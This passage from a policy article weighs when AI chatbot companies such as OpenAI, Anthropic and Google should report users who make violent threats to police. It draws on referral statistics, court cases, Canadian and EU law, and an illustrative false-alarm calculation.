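O'Leary also promised a direct contact with Canadian police, which would help most when an attack is close, and better detection of banned users who return, with priority for the most dangerous. OpenAI has since said that its detection has improved, but it has published no figures. Vennavally-Rao reported that the company declined to tell Mother Jones journalist Mark Follman whether its software ever flagged the second account. If the software never did, looser referral criteria would have made no difference to that account, because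 no reviewer would have seen it.

OpenAI announced more changes on 30 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) lists giving less detailed answers about past mass attacks, automatically ending chats in which a user fixates on seriously hurting someone, and temporarily pausing accounts where this keeps happening. In July, the company had already begun telling parents with linked accounts when it deactivated a teenager's account over violence. A parent may be able to act usefully on much weaker evidence than a police officer would need.

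### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). That is about two a day, or roughly one for every four million users. The company gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so outsiders can't tell how much the looser criteria raised the number. It also did not say how many referrals led to an arrest or which countries they went to.

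The best-documented referral comes from Florida. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), which draws on USA Today, reports that OpenAI alerted the FBI to Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old former Goldman Sachs analyst who had told ChatGPT that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month. The FBI passed two months of his messages to the county sheriff's office in May. Deputies checked on the woman, who had kept screenshots of threats he had sent her directly, and arrested Zhou. In August he pleaded guilty to three felony charges in return for eight years' probation.

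Reporting Zhou looks clearly right, but his case shows little about what the looser criteria add, because his messages would have met the old criteria too. He had named a victim and a deadline, and APPSO's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026) says he had also described where and how he would confront her.

A case in Brazil is harder to assess. Rijo describes a 36-year-old farmer accused of using ChatGPT for two months to talk about killing his young son and attacking the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the farmer for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty and objects that OpenAI handed over only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

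The Florida deputies also received only the user's side of the conversation, according to IT之家. That is a poor way to inform an investigation, because the replies could show that a user was writing a story or that the chatbot had encouraged him. Whatever OpenAI's reason, leaving out the replies also keeps the police from seeing what its own product wrote.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives exact figures for the first half of 2026, including 28 emergency requests from governments and 126,597 reports of suspected child sexual abuse material, which American law requires it to report. The page gives no figure for violence referrals. The first Community Safety Report is due in early 2027, but Rijo points out that OpenAI has not committed to publishing referrals by country.

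### Anthropic and Google

American law mostly leaves these decisions to the companies. APPSO notes that the Stored Communications Act allows a provider to hand over a user's messages in an emergency but does not require it to. Judge Corley has not settled whether the Act covers ChatGPT. Canada's federal privacy law also permits disclosure without consent when someone's life, health or security is threatened.

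Anthropic's privacy policy reserves the right to disclose personal data if the company thinks this necessary to protect someone's health or safety, but gives users little idea of when it would do so. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, criticises the company for reporting two conversations with its chatbot Claude to the police within six weeks without publishing a threshold for either.

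The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) found local records of at least nine police reports that Anthropic made this year over threats to its staff and offices. Five concerned threats that users had made in conversations with Claude. Anthropic gave the police identifying information even when its own security staff doubted that the threat was credible.

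That threshold is much lower than the one OpenAI applied to the Tumbler Ridge shooter. The difference may come from who was in danger, since an employer has obligations to its staff and a threat against a named office is easy to act on. The records don't show how Anthropic would treat a user who threatened strangers.

Google's published rules on government requests allow it to give information to the authorities if it reasonably believes this could prevent a death or serious physical harm, for example in a school shooting. The rules cover Google's services in general, and the company does not appear to have published separate criteria for its chatbot, Gemini. Of the three companies, OpenAI now has the most explicit public rule.

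### What Canada has asked for

Solomon complained that OpenAI brought no "substantial new safety protocols" to their first meeting in February. The Logic reported that he also demanded details of the safety protocols at other AI platforms operating in Canada. He later said that the Canadian AI Safety Institute was looking at OpenAI's protocols, according to a headline from The Canadian Press (2026). The institute, which the federal government set up in 2024, does research and cannot fine a company or force it to change. It does not appear to have published any findings about OpenAI.

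The main legislative response is Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which the federal government introduced on 10 June 2026. DLA Piper (2026) describes its centrepiece as a temporary ban on social media accounts for children under 16, but it would also regulate chatbots and create a Digital Safety Commission to enforce the rules. Chatbot companies would have to "implement emergency measures in crisis situations", according to the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*. The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’ but safety advocates say more work needed* (2026) says these measures would cover self-harm, suicide and violence.

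An emergency measure could be as modest as showing the user a helpline number. Niki Sharma, then British Columbia's attorney general, welcomed the online safety bill but said it lacked a requirement to report violent content to the police, which her government had asked for (Fraser Valley Today, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). According to To Do Canada, a general-interest website, chatbot companies would have to be open about their thresholds for reporting a crisis. OpenAI might then have to tell Canadians what would lead it to call the police, but could still choose that threshold itself.

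The bill is not close to becoming law either. The Legal 500's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* found it still at first reading, with most details left to future regulations, and predicted that it would take several years to come into force. In October the justice minister tabled the formal statement on the bill's effects on constitutional rights, published as Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026). British Columbia has pressed for a national rule and does not appear to have introduced its own bill.

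No American state appears to require AI companies to report violent users to the police either. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, has been in force since January 2026, but it deals with suicide and self-harm and requires companies to direct users to crisis services.

The European Union has gone further. Article 18 of its Digital Services Act requires services that store users' content to alert the authorities promptly if they learn of anything that makes them suspect a crime involving "a threat to the life or safety of a person or persons". The duty covers crimes that are likely to happen as well as those already committed, and the threat need not be imminent. The Act does not create a general obligation to monitor users. OpenAI publishes transparency reports under the Act, but it is unsettled whether Article 18 covers private conversations with a chatbot. If it does, the threshold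 for reporting a user to the police may already be lower in France than in British Columbia.

### How many reports would be false alarms

A made-up example shows what happens when a company lowers its threshold. None of the figures describes a real system.

Suppose an AI company has one billion users and 100 of them are planning an attack. Its software flags 90 percent of the planners and wrongly flags one in 10,000 other users. Few real filters would be that accurate, but this one would still flag about 100,000 people who are not planning an attack, along with 90 who are.

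Reviewers then read the flagged accounts. Suppose they refer 80 percent of the planners and 1 percent of the others to the police. The police receive about 1,072 reports, of which only 72, or about one in fifteen, concern a planner. The company still misses 28 planners, 10 because the software did not flag them and 18 because the reviewers did not refer them.

The table changes one or both steps. The two percentages in each row are the shares of planners and of other people who pass that step.

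| Illustrative rule | Accounts to review | Planners referred | Other people referred | Share of referrals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict reviewers (50% and 0.1%) | 100,090 | 45 | 100 | 31% |
| Starting example (80% and 1%) | 100,090 | 72 | 1,000 | 6.7% |
| Looser reviewers (95% and 5%) | 100,090 | 86 | 5,000 | 1.7% |
| Looser software (99% and 0.1%), starting reviewers | 1,000,099 | 79 | 10,000 | 0.8% |
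| Looser software and looser reviewers | 1,000,099 | 94 | 50,000 | 0.2% |

Each time reviewers loosen the standard for reporting, they make more mistaken reports for each extra planner they find. Going from strict reviewers to the starting example finds 27 more planners and adds 900 mistaken reports, about 33 for each extra planner. Going on to the looser reviewers finds about 14 more planners and adds 4,000 mistaken reports, nearly 300 for each. This happens because strict reviewers already report the most obvious cases, and most of the people reported under a looser standard only sound dangerous.

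Some people would accept 300 unnecessary police visits to prevent one attack like the one in Tumbler Ridge. That number assumes that reporting a planned attack always stops it. If reports stopped half of such attacks, preventing one would take 600 unnecessary visits.

The answer also depends heavily on how many users are planning violence, which nobody knows. With 1,000 planners instead of 100, the starting rule would produce 720 correct reports out of about 1,720, or 42 percent. The example also counts every report of someone who isn't planning an attack as a false alarm, which is too harsh. Someone like Zhou, who threatens one woman, is well worth reporting even if they aren't planning a mass shooting.

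Reviewers' time is a smaller obstacle than it may seem. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" at OpenAI that cannot keep up with disturbing conversations. But at ten minutes per account, about nine full-time reviewers could read 100,000 accounts in a year and just over ninety could read a million, and OpenAI can afford to hire that many reviewers.

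The shooter's first account had already reached reviewers, so flagging more accounts would not have helped there. Lowering every threshold at once would therefore be a crude response to Tumbler Ridge, and the last row of the table shows how many innocent people it could affect.

### Who should set the threshold

Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, thinks the company should not decide alone when to report a user. He now co-directs Maiden Labs, a nonprofit that works to identify AI risks. Marple told Bond that Tumbler Ridge shows the danger of letting AI companies regulate themselves, because the only people who check the safety systems also profit from them. The law could instead require companies to report violent threats, he said.

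Jason Kwon defends OpenAI by saying that professionals who care deeply about safety set the standards with help from outside experts. That may well be true, but it doesn't answer Marple's argument. A conscientious investigator can work for a company that has an interest in making few reports, and outsiders can't check whether the investigator's judgment or the company's interest decided a given case. Marple's argument therefore holds even if the plaintiffs are wrong about Chris Lehane.

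In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, proposes that AI companies publish their standards for escalating a case and the total number of disclosures they make to the police each year. If those standards turn out to be too strict, he would have the government develop uniform ones. He does not want companies to report far more to the police, and warns that a lower threshold would expose users to investigations over private writing. The same logic, he adds, would extend to emails and documents stored online.

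That last warning is fair, but an email service delivers what a user writes to someone else, whereas ChatGPT answers it. The Tumbler Ridge suits allege that some of those answers made things worse. A company whose product responds to users has more reason to act on what it learns from them.

Geist also thinks people should judge OpenAI by its processes and whether it followed them. This would let a company excuse itself by writing a lax rule and following it. His proposal for published standards would reduce that risk, since the public could object to the rule before anyone was hurt.

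Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, takes a position between Geist's and Marple's. In The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026), she called reporting every suspicion "just not workable." paNOW reported that she also said a law could require companies to inform the police when there is deep concern about safety, if Parliament drafted it narrowly.

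A narrow law would have to specify whose concern triggers a report. If it is the company's, executives can decide that they are not concerned enough. California's child abuse law instead requires the individual teacher or doctor who suspects abuse to report it, and forbids supervisors to interfere. A similar rule for AI companies would have required investigators to call the RCMP in June 2025 if, as the plaintiffs allege, they judged the shooter a credible threat and wanted to alert the police. But employees would make many needless reports under such a rule, because they could be punished for staying silent and not for reporting needlessly.

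### Privacy and people who need help

The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy at McGill University opposes any requirement that companies monitor private conversations and report them, which it argues would raise serious problems under Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms. It would rather regulate how companies design chatbots. Safer design could prevent some harm earlier, but a reviewer already reading a frightening conversation would still have to decide whether to report it.

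Ordering AI companies to search their users' messages for the police raises a constitutional problem. Section 8 of the Charter protects people from unreasonable searches by the state, and a court may treat a company acting under such an order as the government's agent. American courts have allowed the system for reporting child abuse material partly because companies choose to search for it. A law that applied only to threats a company had already found would be much easier to defend, but it would also give companies a reason to search less.

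Sean Fraser, the federal justice minister, has said he wants to understand which conversations police are "currently blind to", paNOW reported. That sounds like a plan for surveillance to someone who thinks police should not see private conversations without a good reason, though Fraser would presumably answer that he was talking about preventing another massacre. A Canadian investigation also found that OpenAI had not respected privacy law in developing ChatGPT, according to another Canadian Press headline, which makes it harder to justify giving the company more responsibility for private information.

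APPSO raises the worry that people who fear a report will censor themselves, making those who most need help harder to find. There is some evidence for this beyond the disputed study of therapists and homicide. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American government surveillance. The same fear could lead people to read less about terrorism and to hide violent thoughts from a chatbot, though these are different behaviors.

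Supporters of reporting can point out that the shooter went back to ChatGPT after OpenAI had banned her for what she wrote, so monitoring evidently doesn't silence everyone. They can also say that therapists have long had a duty to protect others and usually explain the limits of confidentiality to new patients. ChatGPT could give a similar warning when a conversation turns violent. A clear warning would be fairer to users, but it would probably also lead some dangerous ones to keep quiet.

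OpenAI tries to protect people in distress by reporting threats against others to the police but not threats of self-harm, according to APPSO. But the two often occur together. Zhou wrote that he would kill himself after killing his ex-girlfriend, and many mass shooters die by suicide. With a looser threshold, OpenAI would report more suicidal people who had also written something angry about someone else.

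For them, a police visit can be dangerous. In June 2020 an officer in Edmundston, New Brunswick, shot and killed Chantel Moore, a 26-year-old Indigenous woman, during a wellness check. Such deaths are rare, but any assessment of the harms of a looser rule should include them, along with the 54 days the Brazilian farmer spent in custody if he turns out to be innocent.

### What the police could handle

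If 2 percent of the company's users lived in Canada, Canadian police would get about 21 reports in the starting example. Even the loosest rule in the table would send them about 1,000. A country with roughly 70,000 police officers could manage that, although a small detachment in a remote town might struggle to keep following up even one difficult case for months.

If the company had a duty to report every suspicion and simply forwarded everything its software flagged, Canadian police would get about 2,000 reports with the starting filter and 20,000 with the looser one, almost all of them wrong. Other chatbot companies, social networks and game platforms would also send reports.

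Researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found in 2024 that American police were struggling with the volume of online child abuse reports, and that many reports lacked the information officers needed to tell which were urgent. Violent fantasies are harder to assess because, unlike most of the material in those reports, they are usually legal, so an officer has to judge what the person will do next with less information.

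Marple's side can reply that poor reports are a reason to set standards for reporting. A law could require a company to send the whole conversation, including the chatbot's replies, and to explain why its reviewers were worried. It could also route less urgent cases to a mental health team. OpenAI has already said it will let adults name a trusted contact whom it can notify when they may need support.

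A good threshold also depends on what the police find after a referral, which companies don't usually know. The police might find a weapon, a frightened ex-girlfriend or someone writing a novel, and unless they tell the company, its reviewers can't learn from their mistakes. If OpenAI's first safety report included those outcomes, legislators could begin to replace the invented percentages in the table with real ones.
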